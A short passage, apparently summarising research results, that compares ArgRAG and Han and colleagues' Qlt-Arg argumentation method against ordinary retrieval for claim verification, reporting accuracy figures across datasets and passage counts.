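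An argument layer can also make a system less accurate. ArgRAG did better than ordinary retrieval in its designers' tests, but did worse on all three sets of claims when Han and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With five passages per claim, ArgRAG was 63.5% accurate on claims from AVeriTeC, compared with 76.5% for ordinary retrieval.

Han and colleagues' method, Qlt-Arg, gives the language model the grounded set as non-binding advice. A selective version does this only when the grounded set excludes at least one passage, and otherwise uses ordinary retrieval. This version beat ordinary retrieval in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. With ten passages per claim, the grounded set included every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in those cases it gave no basis for preferring one passage to another. Using Qlt-Arg on every claim sometimes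 lowered accuracy. On one dataset, with five passages per claim, this was 81.0% accurate, compared with 84.4% for ordinary retrieval and 87.5% for the selective version.
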